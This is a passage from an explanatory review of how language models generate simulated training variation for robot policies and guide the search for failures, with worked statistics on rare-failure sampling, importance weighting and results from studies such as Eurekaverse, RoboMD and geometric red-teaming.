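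The generator produced similar-looking pictures when Yu and colleagues repeated a prompt, so they asked ChatGPT for batches of 20 to 30 different descriptions, specifying weather, time of day, lighting and cultural sites. They collected about 1,000 descriptions per task. They checked small samples of the pictures and reworded their request until the results were reasonable. ChatGPT received no information about the policy's performance.

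For comparison, they trained a second policy on ordinary random textures. The table shows how often each succeeded on the real robot.

| Task | Trials per policy | Random textures | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a cone | 20 | 70% | 100% |
| Follow a football | 20 | 35% | 85% |
| Jump a dark hurdle | 15 | 27% | 87% |
| Jump light hurdles | 15 | 40% | 73% |
| Climb stairs | 10 | 50% | 100% |

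In total, the policy trained on generated images succeeded in 71 of 80 trials, and the policy trained on random textures succeeded in 36. The second policy could find an orange cone by its colour, but it had trouble recognising the pattern on the football and often ran straight into hurdles and stairs. Training on more random textures would probably not fix this, because a random pattern seldom looks like anything the robot has to recognise.

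In detailed simulations of real places, random textures sometimes did better, for example in the tests with a football on a lawn (97% compared with 89%) and with brick stairs (96% compared with 87%). Yu and colleagues suggest that stairs are easier than hurdles because the robot can repeat the same movement once it has recognised the first step, whereas a hurdle requires a well-timed jump.

The experiment measures the benefit of the whole image pipeline. Isolating ChatGPT's contribution would require training another policy on images generated from a single repeated prompt, or from descriptions that a simple program assembled from word lists. Yu and colleagues compared how varied the images from different prompts were, but not the policies that would result from training on them. A third policy, which used a depth camera with a range of 2 metres, succeeded in 64 of 80 trials. Removing colour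 from the robot's input therefore gave most of the benefit of generating realistic images, at least for tasks that depend mainly on shape.

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes GenAug, a related method that needs no simulator. GenAug uses an image generator to change the appearance of a few real demonstrations according to written prompts, while keeping the scene consistent with the task.

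### Textures and clutter

In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model at an earlier stage, to build a library of textures that can serve many tasks. They collected 1,000 descriptions of surfaces by prompting the model and searching the web. An image generator made 20 pictures for each description, and people kept 11,000 of the 20,000 results as textures for tables and backgrounds. The simulator also varies lighting, table height and the wording of the instructions. A model that accepts text and images wrote the sentence templates and object descriptions for those instructions.

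RoboTwin 2.0 adds distractors to the table from a collection of 731 objects in 147 categories. Each object has notes on how it can stand on a table, and the program places the distractors so that they do not overlap. To avoid confusing the policy, it leaves out objects that look like the one the robot has to handle or have a similar meaning. Tobin and colleagues had already shown that a network needs clutter in training, but they scattered simple shapes at random. RoboTwin 2.0 also uses labels, attached to the objects beforehand, that describe what they are.

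Chen and colleagues tested the variation with two VLAs, RDT and $\pi_0$. They trained two versions of each model on 9,600 simulated demonstrations of 32 tasks, one in plain scenes and the other in varied scenes. They then trained both versions on 50 plain demonstrations of each test task. In varied test scenes, RDT's average success was 14.6% after plain first-stage training and 24.8% after varied training, while $\pi_0$'s was 24.9% and 29.1%. Variation in the first stage therefore helped even though the second stage had none, but the gain for $\pi_0$ was modest.

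On a real two-armed robot, RDT succeeded in 17% of trials after training on ten real demonstrations per task, and in 41% after Chen and colleagues added 1,000 varied simulated ones. They did not repeat the real-robot test with 1,000 unvaried simulated demonstrations, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

Neither experiment compares the textures from written descriptions with random colours or checker patterns. Jin and colleagues' study provides indirect evidence, since it varied the same numbers of textures and distractors and so apparently used this library. In that study, the textures helped less than varying the table height by a few centimetres, a range an engineer can set with two numbers and no language model.

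### Writing and revising terrain

DrEureka left people to build terrain such as stairs. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave that job to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. All six researchers had worked on DrEureka, and they describe choosing physics ranges from a list as a restricted form of environment design. Their task was parkour, in which a Go1 has to cross a course of boxes, gaps, ramps and stairs.

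GPT-4o writes each course as a Python program. The program fills in a *height field*, a grid that stores the height of the ground at each point, and lists eight goals for the robot to reach. It also takes a difficulty setting, which might make the gaps wider or the platforms smaller, so one program can produce many courses. A height field can represent stairs but not tunnels, because it stores only one height per point. Loose gravel would need a different kind of simulation.

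Unlike DrEureka's ranges, the courses change during training:

1. GPT-4o writes a first set of programs from a description of the task and one example. A simple check removes terrain with impossible heights.
2. Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own courses.
3. Every policy attempts all the courses written so far. The best one usually becomes the starting point for the next round, and the second-best takes its place in about a quarter of the new training runs.
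4. GPT-4o receives the programs that trained the chosen policy, together with statistics about the terrain and the policy's rewards and success rate. It writes a new version of each program, and the process repeats.

Five rounds took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in fees for GPT-4o.

Liang and colleagues tested the final policy on 20 types of simulated course that GPT-4o had not seen. It reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on courses designed by people, and came close to one trained directly on the test courses. They also removed parts of the procedure:

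- **First courses only:** A policy trained for just as long on GPT-4o's first set did worse. Some of those courses were too easy for it and others too hard.
- **Last courses only:** This also did worse, because the last set suited a policy that already had some skill.
- **Variety without feedback:** Asking GPT-4o to make each course different from the previous ones was not enough.
- **Always harder:** When GPT-4o had to make the courses harder without seeing any results, the policy kept up for the first few rounds and then got worse.

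The feedback was therefore essential, but it is less clear that the changes had to come from a language model. A policy trained on randomly placed ramps and boxes learned almost nothing useful for the test courses, but those obstacles did not evolve with the policy, whereas GPT-4o's did. The experiments lack a control in which a program makes random changes to the terrain and keeps those that train good policies.

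In every version of the experiment, the simulator moved robots to harder or easier versions of a course depending on how many goals they reached, so the human-designed courses already had a numerical curriculum. The policy trained on them learned quickly and then stopped improving. Making familiar obstacles larger was apparently no substitute for arranging obstacles in new ways.

Eurekaverse's policy kept its advantage on a real Go1, where it jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes more than 50 cm high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and completed a staircase. The other policy often triggered the protection that cuts motor power, and it damaged the robot on the ramp. Eurekaverse's policy also coped with chairs and railings beside the staircase, although its training courses had contained neither. Liang and colleagues attributed this partly to the random noise and gaps added to the simulated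 depth images, a form of ordinary numerical randomization.

### Generating whole scenes

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to plan complete scenes for tasks such as putting a pen in a pen holder. GPT-4o writes a structured plan from the instruction, listing the background, the objects to handle, the distractors, and which objects are on or in others. A generator called EmbodiedGen turns the plan into 3D objects that the simulator can use. GPT-4o then checks each scene and discards those that are physically implausible.

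Choi and colleagues generated 100 scenes and used reinforcement learning to improve a version of $\pi_0$ trained on recorded demonstrations. The policy had to pick up one object and place it on another. The lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects varied numerically. The table shows how success in simulation depended on the number of training scenes.

| Scenes used for reinforcement learning | Success in those scenes | Success in 50 other generated scenes |
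|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6% |
| 3 made by hand | 96.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 generated | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 generated | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 generated | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 generated | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 generated | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Training on more scenes made the policy slightly worse in those scenes but much better in new ones. Most of the benefit had come by 25 scenes. Choi and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so the policy had less practice in each scene when there were 50. They suggest this may explain why the gains levelled off.

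The three generated scenes led to much better results than the three made by hand, but the test scenes came from the same generator, which gave the generated scenes an advantage. On 25 other scenes, which Choi and colleagues built by hand using objects from a different generator, the lead was smaller but still clear, at 50.0% compared with 38.4%. One possible reason is that the three generated scenes differed more from one another than the three hand-made ones, which all came from an existing set of simulated tabletops.

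These results support using varied scenes, but they don't show that a language model has to plan them, because no experiment replaced GPT-4o with a program that combined the same generated objects by fixed rules. Rule-based rooms worked very well for *MolmoB0T*, so this control would have been worth running. GPT-4o also received no training results, and the scenes stayed the same throughout training.

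On a real robot, success rose from 21.7% before reinforcement learning to 75% after training on all 100 scenes, with 120 trials for each policy. This improvement includes the effect of reinforcement learning itself as well as that of the scenes. Most of it came from better handling. Errors such as poor grasps and dropped objects fell from 67% of trials to 18%, while misunderstandings of the instruction fell from 18% to 7%. Training in only a few scenes might also have improved grasping, but Choi and colleagues did not test such a policy on the real robot.

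### Ordinary, manageable and difficult conditions

These systems choose variations that help training, which are often not the ones a tester would choose. Suppose a robot handles dry mugs well, drops greasy ones half the time and always drops wet ones. If the reference photographs show a dry kitchen, a realism critic would favour dry mugs. If a wet counter scored one point lower than a dry one, the ideal distribution under DexSim2Real's formula would make wet counters 28 times rarer. A curriculum like Eurekaverse's would start with greasy mugs and add wet ones as the policy improved. A tester would want to try the wet mugs immediately and record what happened.

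Both training aims are reasonable. A robot that will work in one dry kitchen gains little from practising in very different ones, and Eurekaverse's "always harder" experiment showed that training a policy in conditions beyond its ability can make the policy worse.

Rules that keep training scenes unambiguous can remove useful tests. RoboTwin 2.0 leaves out distractors that resemble the target, but a trained policy may fail when such objects are present. In Choi and colleagues' real-world trials, the trained policy misinterpreted its instruction eight times, all in four scenes with a similarly shaped object nearby, such as a fork next to the spoon it had to pick up. Several other scenes with look-alikes produced no such errors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

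None of these systems would use such an error to choose its next variations. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that experience from real use does not change DrEureka's training distribution. The same is true of Eurekaverse, although it revises its courses repeatedly. The only real data DexSim2Real's critic receives are photographs of the robot's surroundings, which do not show where the policy failed.

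## Why is finding failures a different problem from training a robust policy?

A rare failure matters little in training but a great deal in testing. Suppose a robot arm drops its mug only when the mug's friction, the strength of the motors and the delay between commands are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the simulator draws the three values independently, the arm drops the mug in $0.1^3$ of rollouts, or one in 1,000. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy averages 0.999 in training, and fixing the failure could add at most 0.001. A fix that also made the arm fail in 0.2% of ordinary conditions would lower the average, so the policy would score higher in training with the rare failure left in.

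A tester has good reason to care about this failure because some of these conditions may persist in a real kitchen. A robot with worn motors and a slow controller would always have two of them, so it would drop one mug in ten.

### How many rollouts it takes to find a failure

Let $P_F$ be the probability that a fixed policy fails when the computer draws $x$ from the ordinary distribution $p(x)$. If the rollouts are independent, the first failure takes $1/P_F$ rollouts on average. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ rollouts is $1-(1-P_F)^n$, so for a 95% chance the tester needs

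$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-P_F)} \approx \frac{3}{P_F}$$

With $P_F = 0.001$, that means 1,000 rollouts on average and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Now suppose an engineer suspects, or a language model suggests, that slippery mugs, weak motors and long delays are likely to cause failures in combination. The tester draws each parameter only from the worst 27% of its range. A draw then lands in the failure region with probability $(0.1/0.27)^3$, or about 5%. The first failure takes about 20 rollouts on average, and 59 rollouts give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

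This fiftyfold reduction in rollouts matters more when each rollout takes longer. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company preprint on testing pick-and-place robots, reports 10,000 simulated attempts in about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 3,000 random rollouts take about 80 minutes, so the tester hardly needs a good guess. On a real robot, at one minute per trial, they would take 50 hours, while 59 directed trials would take about one hour.

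Much rarer failures take a long time to find, even in simulation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failures with a probability near one in a billion may require billions of random samples. At Kim's speed, a billion rollouts would take about 51 years.

### The cost of a wrong guess

If the language model proposes testing strong motors when the policy fails with weak ones, the directed sampler never draws from the failure region. However long it runs, it finds no failures, and the tester may conclude that the policy is safe.

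Testers can protect themselves by drawing some of the rollouts from the ordinary ranges. Let $\alpha$ be the share of random rollouts and $Q_F$ the probability that a directed rollout fails. Each rollout then finds a failure with probability

$$\alpha P_F + (1-\alpha)\, Q_F$$

The table shows the average number of rollouts before the first failure, with $P_F = 0.001$.

| Share of random rollouts | Good guess ($Q_F$ = 5%) | Wrong guess ($Q_F$ = 0) |
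|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 39 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 22 | 10,000 |
| None | 20 | never |

Spending half the budget on random sampling at most doubles the cost of purely random testing, and a good guess still pays off handsomely.

A tester can do even better by abandoning a guess that produces no failures, for example by switching to random rollouts after 59 directed ones. A wrong guess then adds only 59 rollouts to the usual 1,000, so on these numbers the guess is worth trying even if it has only a 6% chance of being right. A language model can therefore be useful here without being very reliable, provided that somebody limits the number of rollouts spent on each suggestion. However, this limit may lead the tester to abandon a guess that is right but vague. If such a guess gives a 0.5% chance of failure per rollout, 59 rollouts would produce no failures about three times out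 of four.

### Why the failures found do not give a failure rate

A policy's measured failure rate depends on how the test conditions are sampled, so a policy that fails in 5% of directed rollouts does not fail 5% of the time in ordinary use. In the first stage of Kim's experiments, for example, a Franka Panda arm with a hand-written controller made 10,000 attempts spread evenly over eight parameters, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. It succeeded in 33.3% of them. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, kept the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran 10,000 more attempts within them. The same arm and controller succeeded in 63.9% of these attempts.

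This sampler searched for the boundary between success and failure, so it left out many of the hardest conditions and made the controller look better, whereas a sampler that targets failures would make it look worse. Kim also reports a combined success rate of 48.6%, which depends on having run equal numbers of attempts in the two stages.

*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of sampler. If $q(x)$ is the density from which the directed sampler draws, and $f_i$ is 1 when rollout $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

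$$\hat{P}_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f_i$$

The tester weights each failure by its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under directed sampling. In the mug example, the directed sampler draws only from $0.27^3$, or about 2%, of the ordinary volume, so each failure has a weight of about 0.02. In 1,000 directed rollouts, the tester would see about 50 failures, and $50 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$ gives the correct failure rate of 0.001.

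The weighted estimate is also more precise. Its standard error after 1,000 directed rollouts is about 14% of the failure rate, while an estimate from 1,000 random rollouts would have a standard error as large as the failure rate. Random testing would need about 53,000 rollouts to match the weighted estimate's precision.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes the estimate as unbiased for any sampling distribution, but this holds only if the sampler can reach the whole failure region, a condition stated explicitly in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). If the arm also failed in a second region of the same size, where the directed sampler never draws, the estimate would still be 0.001, half the true rate, and its small standard error would not reveal the missed failures.

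Random rollouts also limit the importance weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines random and directed sampling, which statisticians call a *defensive mixture*. If the random share is $\alpha$, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. With an even split, a failure that only the random half can find counts at most double, so one unusual rollout can't dominate the result.

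All this is possible when a language model outputs numerical ranges, because a program can then calculate $q(x)$ exactly. It is not possible when the model writes free-form descriptions, such as "a wet mug behind a glass jug in low evening sun". The model assigns a probability to each sentence it writes, but many other sentences describe the same scene, so the probability of the scene is unknown. Usually nobody knows how often such a scene occurs in real kitchens either, so both parts of the ratio are unknown.

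The failure is still worth fixing, and a tester can sometimes estimate its importance separately. If mugs are wet in 2% of real uses and the policy fails in half of the rollouts with representative wet mugs, then it fails on a wet mug in about 1% of real uses.

Even a correctly weighted estimate depends on the distribution $p(x)$. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls this distribution the *operational likelihood model*, because it should describe the system's operating conditions. Randomization ranges seldom describe those conditions. Kim's friction values run from 0.05 to 1.2 and masses from 50 grams to 2 kg, so the 33.3% success rate applies to that mixture and not to any particular factory.

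### Variations that no parameter expresses

So far, the language model has only helped the tester find failures that random sampling would eventually have found too. It may also suggest conditions that the simulator's parameters can't express, like the reflective door missing from Sadeghi and Levine's training corridors. Suppose the arm fails when a tea towel hangs over the mug, and the simulator contains no tea towels. For this failure, $P_F$ is zero within the existing parameter space, so neither random sampling nor numerical search could find it.

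A language model can suggest the towel because it has learned about kitchens from text. But a person or another program still has to build the towel and simulate how it hangs and slides. If the simulated cloth behaves like cardboard, the failure may be weak evidence of how the robot would handle a real towel.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a drone-testing system that works with whole scenarios. A language model turns a developer's request into a structured description of the mission, the surroundings, other moving actors and possible sources of trouble. A language-model agent then translates this description into commands for a particular simulator. After the run, a language model examines the recorded data and suggests further tests, which a developer reviews.

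In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a drone searches for a missing person in a forested canyon. It loses its target near dense foliage, in gusty wind and with poor satellite positioning. The system could then suggest stronger gusts, different paths for the person or an earlier loss of positioning. A developer might well have left foliage and poor positioning off the original list of parameters, so the first scenario could extend the search beyond that list. The follow-up tests mostly change quantities within that scenario, which a numerical method could also do. Agrawal and colleagues describe an early design and report no measurements, so it's not yet known whether the system finds more failures than simpler methods.

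### Adaptive search as the baseline

Random sampling is a weak baseline for a language model, because numerical methods can beat it too. An *adaptive search* uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose which parameters to try next. When a language model varies the same parameters, adaptive search is the baseline it has to beat.

One of the best-known methods is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their search does not choose one fixed setting per rollout. It chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a turn or a change in climb rate by one of the pilots, and receives the reward

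$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how close the aircraft came to each other), and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The miss distance ranks safe flights by how close they came to a collision, so the search can make progress before it has found any failure. The last term favours likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the failures it finds, the search favours the most likely sequence of events. This is one way to avoid absurd tests like the 50 kg mug.

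Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the other 82, they can't tell whether one was impossible or the search missed it. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, adaptive search found more of these events as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

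Many of the failures required unlikely combinations of maneuvers, such as one aircraft turning fast while the other descended steeply. Others pointed to a design problem. In some encounters between three aircraft, the system commanded the same climb rate for all of them, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this and were working on it.

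*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that outputs how likely each disturbance was and whether a failure occurred. Robot testers may struggle to supply those likelihoods. Lee and colleagues had a statistical model of pilots' behaviour based on a large amount of radar data, but there is probably nothing comparable for mugs and kitchen counters.

### Searching over scene changes

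*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to find scene changes that make a robot arm fail. The arm's policy stays fixed while a second policy, the search agent, learns which changes to make. In the simplest version, the agent chooses from a fixed list. For the Lift task, in which the arm picks up a cube, the list has 21 entries: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four lighting conditions. The agent makes one change after another until the arm fails, and receives a positive reward for failures and a negative one for successes. After training, the probabilities it assigns to the changes serve as a ranking of how likely each is to make the arm fail.

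The second version tries to predict the effect of changes that are not on the list. It works as follows:

1. The arm runs in a limited set of varied scenes, and a program labels each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. A pretrained image model and a pretrained text model turn each scene and its short description into numbers. A further network converts these into a point in a 512-dimensional space.
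3. Training pulls rollouts with the same outcome together in this space and pushes those with different outcomes apart.
4. The search agent moves through the space towards failures. For each point it visits, the program looks up the outcome of the nearest labelled rollout instead of running the arm again.

This lets the search run with little compute, but the agent extrapolates from known failures instead of observing new ones. The pretrained models provide some knowledge of which scenes are similar in meaning, though the search doesn't use a language model to suggest what to try.

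To test the rankings, Sagar and colleagues collected 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD correctly identified the failure in 80.7% of pairs, averaged over three tasks. The best vision-language model tested, GPT-4o with five worked examples, scored 54.3%, hardly better than guessing. On scene changes that were not in its training data, RoboMD's accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task.

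The comparison favors RoboMD because it had learned from many rollouts of the policy and the vision-language models had not. Some of these models' scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2-VL got only 24.6% right on one task, so if it answered every pair, reversing all its answers would have given 75.4%. It may have detected a relevant difference but interpreted it backwards, or the prompt may have been faulty. All the vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

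The failures that RoboMD found were useful for further training. Retraining a policy for the Lift task on failures that RoboMD had ranked highly raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. The same amount of data from three other failures raised it to only 75.4%. Retraining on all the known failures gave 85.5% and used seven times as much data. These are single results and seem rather noisy, since retraining on six failures gave a lower accuracy than no retraining.

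However, this is evidence about training. Sagar and colleagues did not compare RoboMD with random search for finding failures, and the Lift list is short enough to test completely. Taking one option from each of the six groups gives 1,536 combinations. Running ten rollouts of each at the speed of Kim's simulator would take about seven hours. Training RoboMD took about 12 hours per task on a much faster graphics processor. A learned search makes more sense for longer lists, where trying every combination is impossible.

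### Searching over car interiors

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) includes a proper random baseline. It tests models that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. These models do not control a robot, but the testing problem is similar. The paper's tool, ISU-Test, varies a fixed list of features that includes the driver's build and expression, the lighting, luggage, phones and a child seat.

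ISU-Test uses a *genetic algorithm*. It starts with random scenes, renders them and scores the model's answers. It keeps the scenes with the worst answers, then makes new scenes by changing single features or combining features from two scenes. A second score rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones, so the search does not keep producing the same picture.

The score for the answers is the weighted share of features the model identified correctly. Seat belts and children, for example, have a weight of 0.10, and a cola can has 0.05. The table shows the share of scenes that count as failures, first with any mistake and then only with mistakes whose weights total at least 0.2.

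| Model | Any mistake, random | Any mistake, ISU-Test | Larger mistakes, random | Larger mistakes, ISU-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

A fifth, small model failed on every scene by either measure, so the search could not improve on random sampling. For the other four models, the search multiplied the failure rate by 1.2 to 2.1 when any mistake counted, and by about four to ten when only larger mistakes counted. As in the mug example, directing the search helps more when failures are rarer.

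More failures did not necessarily mean more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues clustered the failing scenes by image similarity. In question answering, the search and random sampling both reached every cluster for the three publicly available models, and had almost the same results for the BMW prototypes. When the models had to write captions, the search found a wider range of failures. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, it covered 86% of the clusters, compared with 24% for random sampling. A fair test of a language model would therefore need to count kinds of failure as well as failing rollouts.

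The researchers also recreated 53 scenes in a real car. For 89% of the features, the lighter BMW prototype was either right about both the real and simulated versions or wrong about both. Much of this agreement may come from easy features that it got right in both, so the figure does not show how many simulated failures would recur in reality.

The features came from published work and BMW's experts, so people had already decided what was worth varying. The genetic algorithm could then find bad combinations without any understanding of seat belts or luggage, but it needed a graded score that distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a very poor one, as miss distance does for aircraft. If a test reports only success or failure, and failures occur once in 1,000 rollouts, an adaptive search may have nothing to learn from for a long time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation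 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling methods have to find many failures before they can learn where failures lie. A language model that correctly guesses the first few failures could shorten this stage considerably, even if a numerical search does better from then on.

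## Does semantic direction find failures that random variation misses?

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for changes to an object's shape that make a trained robot-arm policy fail. A vision-language model picked which points on the object to move, an optimiser set how far to move them, and the researchers tested the policy on each new shape in simulation. This search found worse failures than an equally long one that moved randomly chosen points.

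Goel and colleagues used the same policy, simulator and search length for semantic direction and random variation, but they did not check whether the two found different kinds of failure. Most of the other studies below lack either a random baseline or a language model.

### Changing the shape of an object

The method stores an object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. It works as follows:

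1. A program picks up to 25 well-spread points on the surface.
2. GPT-4o receives four pictures of the object with the points numbered, together with their coordinates. It proposes groups of points to move and describes the effect of each. For a bowl, it proposed groups that would widen or narrow the rim, alter the side profile, or change the depth.
3. A second prompt asks GPT-4o to choose one group. The first criterion is whether similar objects exist in the real world, and the second is whether the change would be a good test of the policy.
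4. The optimiser tries ten sets of displacements for the chosen points. A geometry program bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow them, while certain other points stay fixed.
5. The policy attempts the task with each shape in simulation. The optimiser keeps the shapes with the lowest success, varies them, and repeats this for ten rounds.

For example, the model might pick points on a mug's handle. The rollouts would then show whether a thicker or thinner handle is more likely to slip out of the gripper.

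The main experiment used 22 household objects and Contact-GraspNet, a pretrained network that proposes grasps from a 3D scan. A grasp counted as a success only if the gripper still held the object after lifting it and shaking it sideways. The experiment tested each shape with 64 grasp attempts, so searching 100 shapes took about 6,400 simulated grasps per object.

### What the model's choice of points added

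Goel and colleagues replaced the model's choice of points with a random one, and the optimiser with random displacements. The random choice used the model's average number of points. The table shows the largest relative drop in success that each version found, averaged over the 22 objects. If the gripper holds the original object in 80% of attempts and the worst new shape in 20%, the relative drop is 75%.

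| Choice of points | Displacement | Drop in success | Rounds until success halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 63.3% | 10.0 |
| Model | random | 65.1% | 10.0 |
| Random | optimised | 68.4% | 9.0 |
| All points | optimised | 71.4% | 8.9 |
| Model | optimised | 76.3% | 7.3 |

Without feedback from the simulator, the model's choice added only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With feedback, it added 8. The optimiser made a larger difference than the model, adding 5 points to the random choice and 11 to the model's. Presumably the model can often identify which part of an object matters for a grasp, but not which way to move that part or how far. The optimiser can use feedback to search for the direction and distance, so it benefits more from a good choice of part than random displacement does.

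The row for all points helps explain the gain. Each point has three coordinates, so the optimiser has 12 numbers to adjust with four points and 75 with all 25. The smaller search is easier to finish in ten rounds. But small random groups did worse than moving all the points, so the model's choice of points must also have mattered.

It is less clear whether the model needed to know what the object is to choose these groups. Its groups tend to make up a recognisable part, such as the rim of a bowl, while a random group is scattered over the surface. But a simple program could also choose neighbouring points, or points placed symmetrically around an axis. Goel and colleagues did not test such a program, which might have produced some of the 8-point difference.

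The drops are also somewhat inflated, because each one is the worst of about 100 noisy measurements. The study included any object that the gripper originally held in at least 25% of attempts. If an object starts at 25%, testing 100 identical copies would usually produce at least one result of about 12%, an apparent drop of half. If it starts at 80%, the same effect produces a drop of only about 16%. The inflation should be similar in every row of the table, so the ranking is still informative, but Goel and colleagues don't report the spreads needed to judge how reliable the differences are.

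The model seems to have found damaging shapes sooner, rather than finding shapes that could not be produced without it. All versions used the same candidate points, so an optimiser free to move all of them could in principle produce much the same shapes, though it did not find equally damaging ones within ten rounds. Goel and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so it is also unknown whether the model's shapes made the gripper fail in different ways.

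### The model against human choices

Goel and colleagues also had people choose the points and used the same optimiser with both sets. Besides grasping, they tested two policies that insert a USB plug and one that opens a drawer. One insertion policy receives a 3D scan of the scene, and the other receives only positions and joint angles.

| Task | Drop with the model's points | Drop with people's points |
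|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| Insertion, with a 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% |
| Insertion, positions only | 67.4% | 74.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% |

The results are evenly divided, and the largest difference favours people. On the drawer task, the model's points also distorted the object much more, by a standard measure of surface complexity, but did less damage to the policy. The people had apparently found a small change that almost completely stops the drawer from opening.

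On grasping, the model's 8-point lead over random points is a better measure of its contribution than its 13-point lead over people, because people's choices were a weak baseline. With the same optimiser, people's points produced a drop of 63.4%, compared with 68.4% for random points.

For the insertion tasks, Goel and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on how the plug touches the socket, which matters most to a policy that can't see the plug's shape. The model's changes were more visible, so they confused the policy that uses a scan. This explanation is plausible, but both results concern one type of plug. They also found that the model sometimes chose poor points for manufactured parts such as USB connectors, probably because its training data included few of them, and they recommend choosing the points by hand for these parts. A newer model might do better with connectors than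 GPT-4o did.

### Testing the shapes on real robots

To check whether errors in the simulated contact had caused the failures, Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and tried each 40 times with a real robot arm. The policy inserted the original plug in 90% of trials, but only 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with the other. The rates in simulation were 25% and 45%, so the simulator predicted both drops well. In one of the failures they illustrate, the plug turns in the gripper when it touches the socket.

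Grasping success also fell on real hardware, from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials per shape. The insertion policies succeeded in 90% and 82.5% of real trials with the altered plugs after further training on those plugs in simulation.

These results support the method as a whole because they show that the search found real weaknesses, but they don't show that the model was responsible. Goel and colleagues do not report whether people or the model chose the points for the two plugs, and given their advice about connectors, it may well have been people. They also did not print any randomly altered plugs, which might have failed too.

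### When broad sampling finds too many failures

Whether random variation misses failures depends on how robust the policy is. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods that don't use a language model. It tested three VLAs on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks and varied 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects and the light, the camera's position and angle, and some colours. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough to run the policy four times in each of 800 environments.

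- Narrow random sampling drew values close to the simulator's defaults.
- Broad random sampling drew them uniformly from the whole valid range of each parameter.
- CMA-ES moved towards environments where the policy had failed more often.
- The researchers' own method, Q-DEG, also used CMA-ES, but it rewarded failures that differed from earlier ones.

Q-DEG compares environments by the activity inside the policy's network at the start of a rollout. It sorts them into a grid by this activity and gives a high reward when an environment's failure rate is higher than has been usual for its grid cell. Once the search has found many failures with the camera too far left, it therefore gains more by trying different environments. This is a form of *quality diversity* search, which aims for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one.

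All the methods preserved the meaning of the task to some extent. If a random draw puts the bowl far from the plate, the instruction to pick up the bowl next to the plate no longer fits the scene. People therefore wrote constraints that the scene must meet for the instruction to be true, and a program solved an optimisation problem to move the objects the smallest distance that satisfied them.

The researchers counted environments in which the policy both succeeded and failed at least once in four rollouts. Broad random sampling found none for the weakest VLA, 29 for the second and 179 for the strongest, $\pi_{0.5}$. The other methods found hundreds of these environments. With all 25 numbers far from their defaults under broad sampling, the policies failed so consistently that few environments produced even one success.

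So the arithmetic for rare failures does not apply to these policies under broad variation. Finding a failure is easy, and a language model would help little with that. It could still help find failures that are likely in practice, or that differ from each other.

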